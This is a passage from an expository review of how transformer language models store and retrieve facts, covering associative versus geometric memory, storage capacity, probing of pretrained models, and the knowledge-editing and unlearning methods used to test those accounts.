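The first two lines imply that B is greater than D, and the last two imply that D is greater than B, so no numbers can satisfy all four. A model that gets all four right must therefore take different information from the subject depending on the relation, for example through an attention head that passes on a person's birthplace only when the prompt is about birthplace. Such a head would select an attribute in response to a query. For that, the relation has to reach the last position before the subject does, which is the order Geva and colleagues found.

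## Is a fact stored as an entry in a table or in the arrangement of the vectors?

An attention head can pass on a person's birthplace only if the weights hold that birthplace in some form. Theorists have worked out two possible forms. In one, each subject's vector is an arbitrary label, and a matrix of weights acts as a lookup table that connects labels to attributes. In the other, training arranges the vectors so that their positions encode the facts, as the positions of towns on a map encode the distances between them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from small models trained on invented facts, where researchers know exactly what there was to learn.

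### A table in a single matrix

The simplest mathematical version of the table is the linear associative memory. Neural-network researchers have studied such memories since 1972, and in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) Alberto Bietti and colleagues applied the idea to the weights of transformers. Each fact is a pair made up of a key k (the subject's vector) and a value v (the attribute's vector). To store one pair, multiply every number in v by every number in k. The resulting grid is called the outer product, vkᵀ. To store many pairs, add their grids together:

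W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

To read a value, multiply the matrix W by its key. Multiplying vkᵀ by any vector q gives v times the dot product k · q, so the first key returns

Wk₁ = (k₁ · k₁)v₁ + (k₂ · k₁)v₂ + … + (kₙ · k₁)vₙ

If every key has length 1, the first term is the value we wanted. The remaining terms are crosstalk, and each one is proportional to the overlap between its key and k₁. If the keys are at right angles to each other, their dot products are zero and the crosstalk disappears.

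Suppose a matrix stores two capitals, using vectors of two numbers. Let France be (1, 0) and Belgium (0, 1), and let Paris be (0, 1) and Brussels (1, 0). Adding the outer product of each capital with its country gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This matrix looks up both capitals exactly, since multiplying it by France gives (0, 1), which is Paris, and multiplying it by Belgium gives (1, 0), which is Brussels.

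Now let the two countries have similar keys, with Belgium's at (0.8, 0.6). This key still has length 1, but its overlap with France's key is 0.8. The rows of the matrix become (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and multiplying the matrix by France's key gives (0.8, 1), or one part Paris to 0.8 parts Brussels. A model chooses the word whose vector has the largest dot product with this result. Paris scores 1 and Brussels 0.8, so the answer is still right, though by a smaller margin.

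Finally, add Switzerland, with the key (0.8, −0.6), and Bern, with the value (0.8, −0.6). The scores are then as follows.

| Key | Paris | Brussels | Bern |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.52 | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| Belgium | 0.63 | 1.22 | 0.60 |
| Switzerland | 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.74 |

The matrix now returns Brussels for all three countries. France's key overlaps with those of both its neighbours, and because the vectors for Brussels and Bern are similar, the two stray contributions point in similar directions and add up. If the three capitals' vectors had been at right angles to each other, Paris would still have scored highest, by 1 to 0.8. Crosstalk causes serious errors when similar keys are paired with similar values, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) formalizes this by writing crosstalk as the product of a pattern of key overlaps and a pattern of value overlaps.

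The errors come from building the matrix by simple addition, not from its size or the vectors. With the same vectors, a matrix of the same size with the rows (0, 8) and (1, 6) gives the right capital for all three keys. An observer who saw only the first matrix's answers might well call it associative, since the key for France returns the capital of a similar country.

### How many facts fit

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) explains that a memory can return each value exactly only if its keys are at right angles to each other. At most d vectors of d numbers can meet that condition, so a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, with a million entries, would hold only a thousand facts. But a language model only needs the right word to score higher than every other word. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) uses this criterion to define when an MLP stores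 a set of facts.

This weaker requirement allows far more facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a d × d matrix can store close to d² facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the keys and values point in random directions. A rough calculation shows why. Two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d. An unrelated fact changes a wrong answer's score by the product of a key overlap and a value overlap, which is about 1/d. The changes from n such facts have random signs and partly cancel, so they total about √n/d. This total stays well below 1, the score of the right answer, as long as n is well below d².

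The proof assumes that no two subjects share an attribute. When many do, as with people born in London, their stray contributions all raise the score of the same word, and the capacity can fall to about d.

Two groups have since found the exact limit for random vectors. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that the best matrix can store n facts if n log n is below d²/2, and that no matrix can above that threshold. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold by studying an easier problem in which each subject has its own separate list of wrong answers. They also give the limit for simple addition, which requires n log n to be below d²/8. For d = 1,000, these formulas allow about 46,000 facts for the best matrix and about 13,000 for simple addition.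 The formulas are exact only for extremely large matrices, and smaller ones can hold somewhat more.

Giorlandino and colleagues also explain how the best matrix outperforms simple addition. In both cases, the scores of wrong answers form a bell curve, and the right answer must score higher than all of them. With simple addition, the scores of right answers vary too, so their average has to be very high for even the lowest to exceed the highest wrong score. The best matrix keeps the scores of right answers close together, just above the level required.

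Barnfield and colleagues show that beyond the limit, a matrix no longer ranks the right answer first for every fact, but can still rank it near the top. A model with an overloaded table would therefore often produce plausible wrong answers, with the right one ranked just below.

Similar results hold for MLPs, which have neurons, unlike single matrices. Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP with m neurons can store roughly m × d facts, and the small networks they trained followed this rule. *Birth of a Transformer* notes that an MLP can also remove some crosstalk by ignoring weak matches. In the example above, if neurons responded only to overlaps greater than 0.8, those for Belgium and Switzerland would not activate when the input was France.

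In a task closer to real recall, Nichani and colleagues hid a subject and a relation among meaningless tokens and required a one-layer transformer to output the attribute. They proved that the transformer can get every fact right if it has either enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. So there is no mathematical reason for every model to keep its facts in MLPs, which makes the differences that Choe and colleagues reported between GPT-2 and Qwen less surprising.

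Storing more facts in shorter vectors makes training harder. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* and found that models with shorter vectors, which overlap more, need more training examples. They need even more when the relevant token is hidden in a longer text. A model can therefore learn fewer facts in training than it has room to store.

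### Angles in real models

These theorems assume that keys point in random directions. *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?* (Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli, 2025) examines whether this is true in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B. It focuses on the second matrix of the MLP, which converts a pattern of neuron activations into an output. If this matrix is a linear associative memory, the activation patterns are its keys, and the angles between them show how much crosstalk to expect.

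The patterns for randomly chosen tokens were relatively close to being at right angles to each other, as the theory requires, but those for the subjects of facts overlapped significantly more. Real models are therefore further from the ideal table for the subjects of facts, which matter most here, than for random tokens.

It is less clear how much harm this overlap does, because an angle shows only that vectors could interfere, not that they cause errors. *TANSAR* (2026) reports simulations in which average squared crosstalk rose more than fourfold when keys were correlated in the way that related meanings produce. But a table can evidently work despite a good deal of overlap, since with random values the right one still came first at least 98 per cent of the time, even with four times as many key-value pairs as dimensions.

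The overlap between keys that Gupta and colleagues found would be a nuisance in a table. But if the positions of the vectors carry information, France and Belgium ought to have similar vectors.

### Geometric memory

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues argue in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026) that models often store facts in the arrangement of the vectors, which they call geometric memory. They represent a set of facts as a graph, in which each entity is a point and an edge joins two entities that occur together in training. The model learns a vector for each entity u, called its embedding and written Φ(u). The two kinds of memory compute the model's score for an entity v, given u, differently.

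| | Associative memory | Geometric memory |
|---|---|---|
| Score for v given u | Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v) | Φ(u) · Φ(v) |
| Embeddings | Arbitrary labels, nearly at right angles | Arranged to reflect the shape of the graph |
| Where the facts are | In the matrix W | In the embeddings |
| Which pairs score highly | Only pairs joined by an edge | Pairs that are close in the graph, even several edges apart |
| Accuracy for a single pair | Precise | Approximate |

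Suppose that a model learns which stations are next to each other on a railway line, from the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D. In an associative memory, A has a high score with B and none with either C or D. A geometric memory might place the four stations in order along a curve, so that A ends up closer to C than to D, although A never appeared with either of them. (In both columns the formula is the simplest case. The authors also count a memory as geometric if the arrangement appears in a later layer, or if only a probe can bring out the distances.)

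Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested which kind of memory a model has, using a task that one of them had helped design to make language models fail. The task uses a "path-star" graph, in which many separate arms of equal length extend from a central point. Given the point at the tip of an arm, the model has to output the whole path from the centre to that tip. The difficult step is the first one, choosing the right arm. After that, each point leads to only one new point.

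In the original version of the task, the prompt lists all the edges of a new graph, and models fail even when the graph is tiny. In the new version, the model must learn one very large graph during training. It trains on every edge in both directions, and on choosing the first step for 75 per cent of the arms. The test uses the remaining arms, for which training covered the individual edges but never required the model to connect the tip with the centre.

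A model with only a table would have to start at the tip and look up each preceding point in turn until it reached the first point on the arm. Training should have great difficulty producing this chain of lookups. Each step of gradient descent has to reduce the error, but a model that gets five of six lookups right still picks the wrong arm, and its error is no smaller than that of a random guess. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, and nothing guides the search. The experiment removed the help that earlier successes had relied on, such as shorter paths to practise on first or feedback about the points in between.

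Nevertheless, the models learned the task. On graphs of up to 50,000 points, with arms six to ten steps long, both transformers and Mamba, an architecture without attention, chose the first step on unseen arms far more often than chance, and in some cases every time. The models failed when their embeddings were fixed at random values, so that only a table was possible.

The arrangement of the embeddings explains the success. In the trained models, the embedding for the tip of an arm was closer to that of the first point on the same arm than to those of the first points on other arms. Storing the edges this way lets the model choose the arm in one step, by finding the neighbour of the centre that best matches the tip, instead of performing ten lookups in a row.

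One might suspect that practising whole paths created this arrangement, but it also appeared in models trained only on single edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several other explanations and rejected them:

- The models had room for a table. On small graphs, the same networks learned all the edges with their embeddings frozen.
- The table was not harder to find. On one small graph, it formed within two steps of training, while the geometry took about a hundred.
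- The geometry was not a much more compact description. For graphs like these, a table takes at most about twice as much space.

A simpler network that consists only of embeddings can explain part of the effect. Even when it has plenty of room and trains only on single edges, it comes to represent mainly the large-scale shape of the graph and filters out finer detail. But this network has no separate matrix for storing a table, so it cannot show why a transformer, which could use either form, tends towards the geometric one. The paper suggests that transformers may use a mixture of the two, since their embeddings are less neatly arranged than those of the simpler network.

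The authors acknowledge other limits to their evidence. Their facts are symbols without meaning, the graphs have a few special shapes, and the models are small or medium-sized and trained from scratch. They also have no general method for measuring how much of a deep network's memory is of each kind. And they accept that the table is an adequate description when facts are unrelated. France–Paris and Peru–Lima share no entity, so a list of capitals gives a model very little structure to learn. But the facts a language model learns about France are connected, because Paris, Lyon, the Seine and thousands of other entities occur in facts about each other.

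### A vector that contains its own answers

Edges in a path-star graph have no labels, so the task cannot show how a model would distinguish France's capital from its currency. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) adds relations. Each of N subjects has one attribute for each of R relations, and all the attributes come from the same pool. The pairings are random, so the model has to memorize every one.

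In the mathematical construction, a subject's embedding stores the facts about it in R blocks, each holding a code for one attribute. The MLP, which stores no facts, takes the embedding and the relation's index and sets every block to zero except the one for that relation.

This solves the problem of Albert Einstein and Mildred Harnack, which simple addition could not. Let +1 be the code for Germany and −1 the code for the United States, and let the first block hold the country of birth and the second the country of death. Einstein is then (+1, −1) and Harnack is (−1, +1). "Born in" is relation 1 and "died in" is relation 2. For each block, the MLP computes

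[x − f]₊ − [−x − f]₊

Here x is the number in the block, f is twice the difference between the block's own number and the relation's number, and [z]₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. In the block that matches the relation, f is 0 and the formula gives x. In the other block, f is 2 and both brackets contain negative numbers, so the result is zero. Adding the results from the blocks gives +1 for Einstein's birth, −1 for his death, −1 for Harnack's birth and +1 for her death, all correct.

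The construction needs an embedding of 6R log₂ N + 1 numbers, so doubling the number of subjects lengthens each vector by only 6R numbers. The MLP also stays small, with a width proportional to R log N. But every subject still needs its own vector, and the total number of parameters is about the same as before. The facts have moved from the MLP to the list of embeddings, which has one entry for each subject. In that sense, there is still a table, but its entries now contain the answers, whereas the keys in a linear associative memory are arbitrary labels.

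A construction proves only that a solution exists. To test whether training finds it, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Vectors of 128 numbers were enough for perfect recall when the embeddings were learned, but with embeddings frozen at random values, the model needed 512 numbers per vector for 16 relations. The required length grew logarithmically with the number of subjects for learned embeddings and much faster for frozen ones. Linear probes, one per relation, could read the right attribute from the learned embeddings almost perfectly, and they also worked for subjects they had not been trained on.

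The researchers then intervened. When they altered a subject's vector so as to change one attribute, the model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others. Their most important experiment went further and replaced all the facts at once:

1. They trained a model on one set of facts, and fitted a linear map for each relation from the subjects' vectors to the attributes.
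2. They froze the model, including the MLP, and randomly drew an entirely new set of facts.
3. For every subject, they calculated the vector from which the old maps would read the new attributes, and put it in place of the old vector.
4. They tested the model on the new facts without any further training.

The paper reports that the frozen MLP achieved "substantial accuracy" on the new facts. If it had stored the original facts, it should have done no better than chance. The same procedure gave near-chance results in models trained with frozen random embeddings, as expected if those MLPs had memorized particular facts. So the same architecture can use either kind of storage, depending on whether its embeddings can change.

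The experiment separates holding the attribute from picking it out, two jobs that the phrase "the model stores the fact in its MLP" doesn't distinguish. The experiment doesn't show that the model could easily learn new facts, because the researchers calculated the new vectors in exactly the format the MLP already used.

### What happens when there is too little room

The two kinds of storage also fail differently. Ravfogel and colleagues gave some models vectors that were too short for 16 relations and classified their errors. One model, with 48 numbers per vector, answered 59 per cent of questions correctly. In 84 per cent of its errors, it gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, which is like naming the United States as Einstein's country of birth. On average, it gave about as much probability to the subject's other attributes combined as to the correct one. In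 a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, only 39 per cent of errors were another attribute of the right subject.

The associative account predicts these intrusions, but here a mechanism built for selection produces them because it has too little space to keep the blocks apart. An intrusion in a real model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no selector.

To answer a question that chains relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", in a single pass, a model must find the wife before it can find the mother. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this takes a lot of capacity. For a chain of k relations, a transformer with k layers can use a very wide MLP as a table of every subject and relation, with a width proportional to the number of subjects (N) times the number of relations (R). Alternatively, it can store the answers to every possible chain in the subject's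 vector, whose length then grows roughly as Rᵏ log N. With 16 relations and chains of four, each subject has 65,536 answers. They also prove that no transformer can do much better than these two solutions at the extremes, although their bound leaves a gap for vectors of intermediate length.

The vector needs only about R log N + k numbers if the model writes down each intermediate answer, a procedure known as chain of thought. Once it has written the wife's name, it can fetch her vector from the list of embeddings and select her mother from that vector. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that did this answered chains of up to four relations almost perfectly, while accuracy fell sharply in those that had to answer at once. These experiments don't establish how far real language models can chain facts internally.

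This theorem is compatible with the path-star results, in which models found a point up to ten steps away in a single pass, because the two involve different kinds of facts. In the path-star task, all the points on one arm lead back to the same first point, so a model can put them close together and reuse that arrangement for every tip. Ravfogel and colleagues use random relations, whose combinations share no such pattern. The arrangement of the vectors can shorten a chain of reasoning only when the facts follow a pattern.

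### Signs of it in pretrained models

All these experiments use small models trained on artificial facts, but Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the same structure in five pretrained language models, the largest being Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. For subjects such as people, companies and films, they trained a linear probe for each relation to predict the output vector for the answer's first token from the model's activation at the subject's last token. They then tested each probe on new subjects.

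They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average over the five models ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. On T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text with facts from Wikidata, the probes for three of the models ranked the right answer first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 14 to 18 per cent of cases.

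So the vector for a subject often contains several of its attributes in a form that a linear map can extract. But as with the Othello probes, this is only a correlation, and the researchers did not repeat the freeze-and-swap experiment on a pretrained model. Some of the probes' success may also come from guesswork. When the subject was a person, the probes already scored 0.44 on the embeddings of the name's tokens, before the first layer, presumably in part because a name gives clues to a person's gender, language and country.

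The scores rose through the middle layers, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that information about the subject builds up gradually. The rise also suggests how both kinds of storage could work together. Each artificial subject was a single token with its own embedding, whereas "Michael Jordan" has no embedding of its own. Early MLPs could build a vector for him by working as a table, with the combination of names as the key, and later layers could select the sport from that vector. The subject vector that looks geometric would then be the output of a key-value memory.

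### Associative in content, retrieval in operation

The word "associative" can describe what a memory holds or how a model reads it, and these two experimental traditions show that a memory can be associative in one sense but not the other. For example, a matrix that stores which entities occurred together holds associations in the eighteenth-century sense, bare pairs formed by experience. But reading it is retrieval, because a key returns only its own value, apart from crosstalk. If the key combines the subject and the relation, the same matrix meets every requirement of the retrieval account.

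A geometric memory can place two entities close to each other even if they never appeared in the same text. If the model simply moves from one vector to the nearest others, the result looks like spreading activation, and Sukarno will bring up Bangkok as well as Jakarta. But a selector can also read a geometric memory, with a result as specific to the question as that of a database query. For example, the small MLPs of Ravfogel and colleagues take one attribute from a vector that contains sixteen.

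We can't tell which account of recall is right from how a model stores facts. Asking for a country's currency instead of its capital tests how the model reads its memory, because a mechanism that selects facts by relation should switch to the currency under either form of storage. Changing a single stored fact tests the storage itself. In a table with well-separated keys, the change should leave other entries unaffected, but in a geometry, moving one vector changes its distance from all the others, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect to make editing harder.

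The freeze-and-swap experiment is more awkward for the dispositional account than any result about storage. The researchers wrote thousands of new facts into the subjects' vectors by calculation, and the model then gave many of the new answers, although no training had linked those answers to those cues. A dispositionalist can correctly say that changing the vectors changed the model's dispositions. But the researchers could know which numbers to change for each new attribute only because something inside the model corresponded to that attribute.

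## Can one fact be changed without changing others?

If a language model stores facts as separate items, an editor who knows how it stores them should be able to replace one without changing the rest. Ravfogel and colleagues came close to this in small models trained on invented facts by calculating new vectors for the subjects. Nobody has an equally exact description of how a pretrained model stores facts, so an editor has to start with a guess. The most influential guess is that an MLP in the middle layers works as a linear associative memory, with the subject as its key.

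### Writing a new fact into an MLP

Meng and colleagues, whose causal tracing had pointed to these MLPs, built an editing method on this guess and called it Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME changes one matrix, W, in one MLP, which converts neuron activations into an output. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the editor does the following:

1. Find the key. Run the model on fifty short random texts followed by "Space Needle", record the neuron activations at the subject's last token, and average them. Call the result k₀.
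2. Find the new value. Search for a vector v₀ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search penalizes vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. Write the pair into the matrix.

The third step uses the formula

W′ = W + (v₀ − Wk₀)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k₀ / (k₀ · C⁻¹k₀)

The bracket is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now. The vector u determines how much of that difference is added to the output for each key. Its dot product with k₀ is 1, so the new matrix returns v₀ for the Space Needle. The output for any other key k changes by the difference multiplied by u · k, which is zero if k is at right angles to u. The matrix C limits these changes. It is the sum of the other keys' outer products with themselves, which Meng and colleagues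 estimated from Wikipedia text. The formula gives the matrix with the smallest total squared error on the old pairs among all those that satisfy W′k₀ = v₀.

The countries from the last section show the limits of this protection. France's key was (1, 0) and Belgium's was (0.8, 0.6). Adding the change along France's key would give Belgium 80 per cent of it. With C, the formula gives u = (1, −4/3), whose dot product with Belgium's key is zero, so Belgium's stored capital doesn't change. But if the matrix also stores Switzerland, at (0.8, −0.6), no nonzero vector of two numbers is at right angles to both neighbours' keys. The formula then gives u = (1, 0), and each neighbour receives 80 per cent of the change. Each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, which leaves much more room, but there are also many more subjects to protect.

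The key identifies only the subject. The value encodes the relation, and it must supply the new city along with everything else this layer contributes about the Space Needle. ROME therefore replaces everything the layer contributes about a subject, and relies on the penalty in the second step to keep the rest unchanged.

To score edits, Meng and colleagues compiled 21,919 false statements to which models assign low probability. An edit succeeds if it makes the new attribute more probable than the true one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to other wordings. The neighbourhood score tests whether the true attribute stays more probable than the new one for similar subjects that share it, such as other places in Seattle. The table gives percentages for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL.

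| | New fact | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning also changed many neighbouring facts, while ROME left nearly all of them as they were. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It wrongly placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

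ROME shows that changing one MLP can control the model's answer. This doesn't establish that the MLP stored the old fact, because a component can affect an answer without storing the fact, just as railway points control where a train ends up without containing the destination. Even if the MLP did store the old fact, it might have stored other facts too.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

If ROME worked by replacing a stored item, it should work best at the layer where the item is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They traced each fact through the model, edited it at nine layers, and compared the results.

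Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change, but editing the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, ROME achieved on average 99 per cent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. It achieved more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

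An average of 99 per cent leaves little variation to predict, so the correlation at layer 6 is weaker evidence. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they tried to erase a fact instead of replacing it. They then made the editing task as similar to tracing as they could, using the same noisy input and the same target answer. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

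Meng and colleagues had reported that edits worked best in roughly the layers that tracing identified. But they compared averages over many facts, which can peak in the same layers even if the results for individual facts are unrelated. Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough edit to one layer overrides what the others contribute.

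An inserted fact can also look different in the weights from one the model learned. As *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains, every row of the matrix ROME adds is a multiple of the same vector, and investigators can use this regularity to identify the edited layer. So ROME shows one way an MLP can hold a fact, but training may have stored the original fact differently.

### Knowledge neurons

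Damai Dai and colleagues looked for facts in individual neurons in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). Their method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal level and adds up the effect on the probability of the answer. It keeps the neurons, usually two to five, that score highly for many wordings of the same fact. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" made the model express the fact more weakly, and amplifying them had the opposite effect.

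Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They examined how BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, chooses between "that" and "those" before a noun. They found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that", so grammatical number appeared to be at least as localized as a fact.

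When Niu and colleagues switched off the plural neuron, words such as "both" and "several" became less probable, but so did "scattered". English allows "scattered" with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it occurs more often with plurals. The neuron therefore reflected which words tend to occur together, which is not quite the grammatical rule. Switching off these neurons reversed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Niu and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons changed a fact in 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

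They also tested ROME with synonyms. After an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In a larger test, they edited people's fields of work in the model and checked whether their occupations changed to match, for example whether someone now in linguistics became a linguist. ROME made the original change in 99.8 per cent of cases, but did much worse on the occupations. They concluded that MLPs store patterns of wording, which they call "token expression patterns", and that these do not amount to knowledge.

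The grammar experiment does show that the search finds neurons behind any regular feature of the output, so finding neurons this way doesn't prove that they hold a fact. The low success rates are weaker evidence. They suggest that a fact doesn't depend on just five neurons, but a fact spread over hundreds would give the same result. The toothache example shows only that the edit missed a synonym, which would also happen if "toothache" and "tooth pain" led to different keys.

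### The subject's other facts

ROME's neighbourhood score covers facts about other subjects, but not other facts about the same subject. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) developed tests for these in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to another team, his league and country of residence may also have to change. The researchers call these consequences ripple effects. Other facts should stay the same, so giving the musician Prince a new brother should not change who his mother is.

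They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Besides ROME, they tested MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the changes, and MEMIT, a version of ROME that can edit many facts at once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL.

| After the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected facts about the subject stay the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
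| Facts that follow logically change | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The new attribute leads to its own facts (the profession of Prince's new brother) | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Other subjects lead to the new fact (the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label) | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

The edits worked much better when the question used another name for the subject. "Prince Roger Nelson" produced the new answer about as reliably as "Prince", with at least 86.8 per cent accuracy in every setting. This limits what we can conclude from the results of Niu and colleagues, because an edit to a person can carry over to that person's other names even if an edit fails to carry over from "linguistics" to "linguist".

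A model's failure to update the consequences of an edit is not evidence against separate storage, since correcting a capital on one page of an almanac also leaves the old capital on every other page. Damage to facts that the edit should have left unchanged is harder to reconcile with separate storage. After a successful ROME edit, the model got wrong more than three-fifths of the facts about the subject that it had known and that should have stayed the same. This is not very surprising, because ROME changes the record for a whole subject, but it does mean that the weights it changes affect more than the one fact.

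Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers that GPT-2 gave after ROME edits and found that most were new errors. The model repeated the old answer in 27 per cent of cases, gave no real answer (such as "unknown") in 31 per cent, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 42 per cent.

The researchers got much better results when they left the weights alone and put the change in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". For well-known subjects, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model kept 78.0 per cent of the unaffected facts this way, compared with 20.6 per cent after a ROME edit. The model could evidently keep a subject's facts apart when the prompt contained the new one. Much of the damage therefore comes from how ROME changes the weights, and it doesn't show that the facts were inseparable before the edit.

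### Edits that break a pattern

It isn't always clear which other facts an edit should change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, give the example of editing a model to name Reggie Miller, rather than Michael Jordan, as the most valuable basketball player of 1998. Should the model now deny that Jordan's team reached the finals that year? To avoid such questions, they trained a two-layer transformer on invented facts whose consequences they could calculate exactly.

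In one experiment, the same 2,048 entities were arranged in three circles, each in a different random order. Each fact was about which entity was one to four steps away from another in a given direction. The model learned to recall between 94 and 99 per cent of these facts, depending on the circle, and its activations arranged the entities in a ring.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to correct single facts that the model had got wrong. Each correction lowered recall by about 22 percentage points on average, and recall fell as much on the two circles that did not contain the fact as on the one that did. Inserting a false fact did more damage the further it was from the truth. On a circle that ROME was supposed to protect, accuracy fell by 1.9 points when the new answer was one step from the old one and by 66.7 points when it was two steps away.

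To measure the distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

D is the table of distances before the edit, D′ is the table afterwards, and the double bars mean a table's overall size. R was about 1.8 for false facts one step away and about 28 for false facts four steps away. After corrections, the distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy. The researchers call this damage "representation shattering".

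Something similar happened in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose activations arrange the months in a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. The further the inserted answers were from the truth, the more the ring lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

This is good evidence that an edit designed for a table can damage a geometric memory, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues expected. But positions on a circle depend on each other, so a false position contradicts many true facts, whereas a change to an arbitrary pairing, such as Peru and Lima, does not. Geometric storage also doesn't rule out separate changes if the edits follow the arrangement the model has learned, as those of Ravfogel and colleagues do.

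Other researchers link side effects to how a model's vectors are arranged. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes them mainly to correlations between the model's internal vectors, and *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) aims to predict ripple effects from how entangled the model's representations are. The first paper uses "ripple effects" to mean unwanted damage, whereas Cohen and colleagues use the term for changes an edit should cause.

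### Editing and unlearning since 2025

Editing works less well in ordinary use than the early scores suggest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a Llama 2 model's wrong answers. The edited models answered correctly 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent on the usual tests.

Those tests fed the model the correct answer one token at a time as it answered, so an early mistake could not lead to others. They also cut the answer off at the correct length, which hid any errors that followed. Without this help, ROME succeeded in 58.5 per cent of cases and a form of fine-tuning in 61.1 per cent. A newer method called GRACE fell to 1.2 per cent, mainly because the models it edited gave the right answer and then added false information.

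Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits, but they looked for them in unrelated facts, such as the date of a London clock tower after an edit about a photographer's husband. When they applied 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, average success fell to about 10 per cent. Researchers were still working on this collapse in 2026 (*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*). *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) lists over-applied edits and inconsistent answers among the remaining risks.

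The same question arises in unlearning, which aims to remove information, often private or dangerous, from a model without training a new one from scratch. If the model stores the information as a separate item, deleting that item should stop the model from revealing it in response to any question.

In practice, much of the "unlearned" information can be recovered. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning reduces a model's attention to certain key words, and tested whether emphasizing those words in the prompt was enough to recover the information. This recovered about twice as many facts as randomly sampling the model's answers did. For the recovered facts, training had made the query fail but had not removed the information. This resembles the view in psychology that the old bond survives extinction underneath newer ones.

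A model can also recover an unlearned fact by inferring it from related facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that this is often possible, and proposes removing enough of the related facts that the unlearned one can no longer be inferred. This led to much deeper forgetting than removing the fact alone. However, recovering a fact by inference doesn't show that the original item survived. Someone who has forgotten a friend's birth year can still calculate it from the friend's age.

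### An item without an address

A defender of retrieval can account for most of this evidence by dropping the assumption that each fact is stored in one place. A linear associative memory spreads every key-value pair over the whole matrix, and a model might also keep several copies of a fact in different layers. This would explain why knowledge neurons rarely determine an answer, and why an edit can work in a layer where tracing did not locate the fact.

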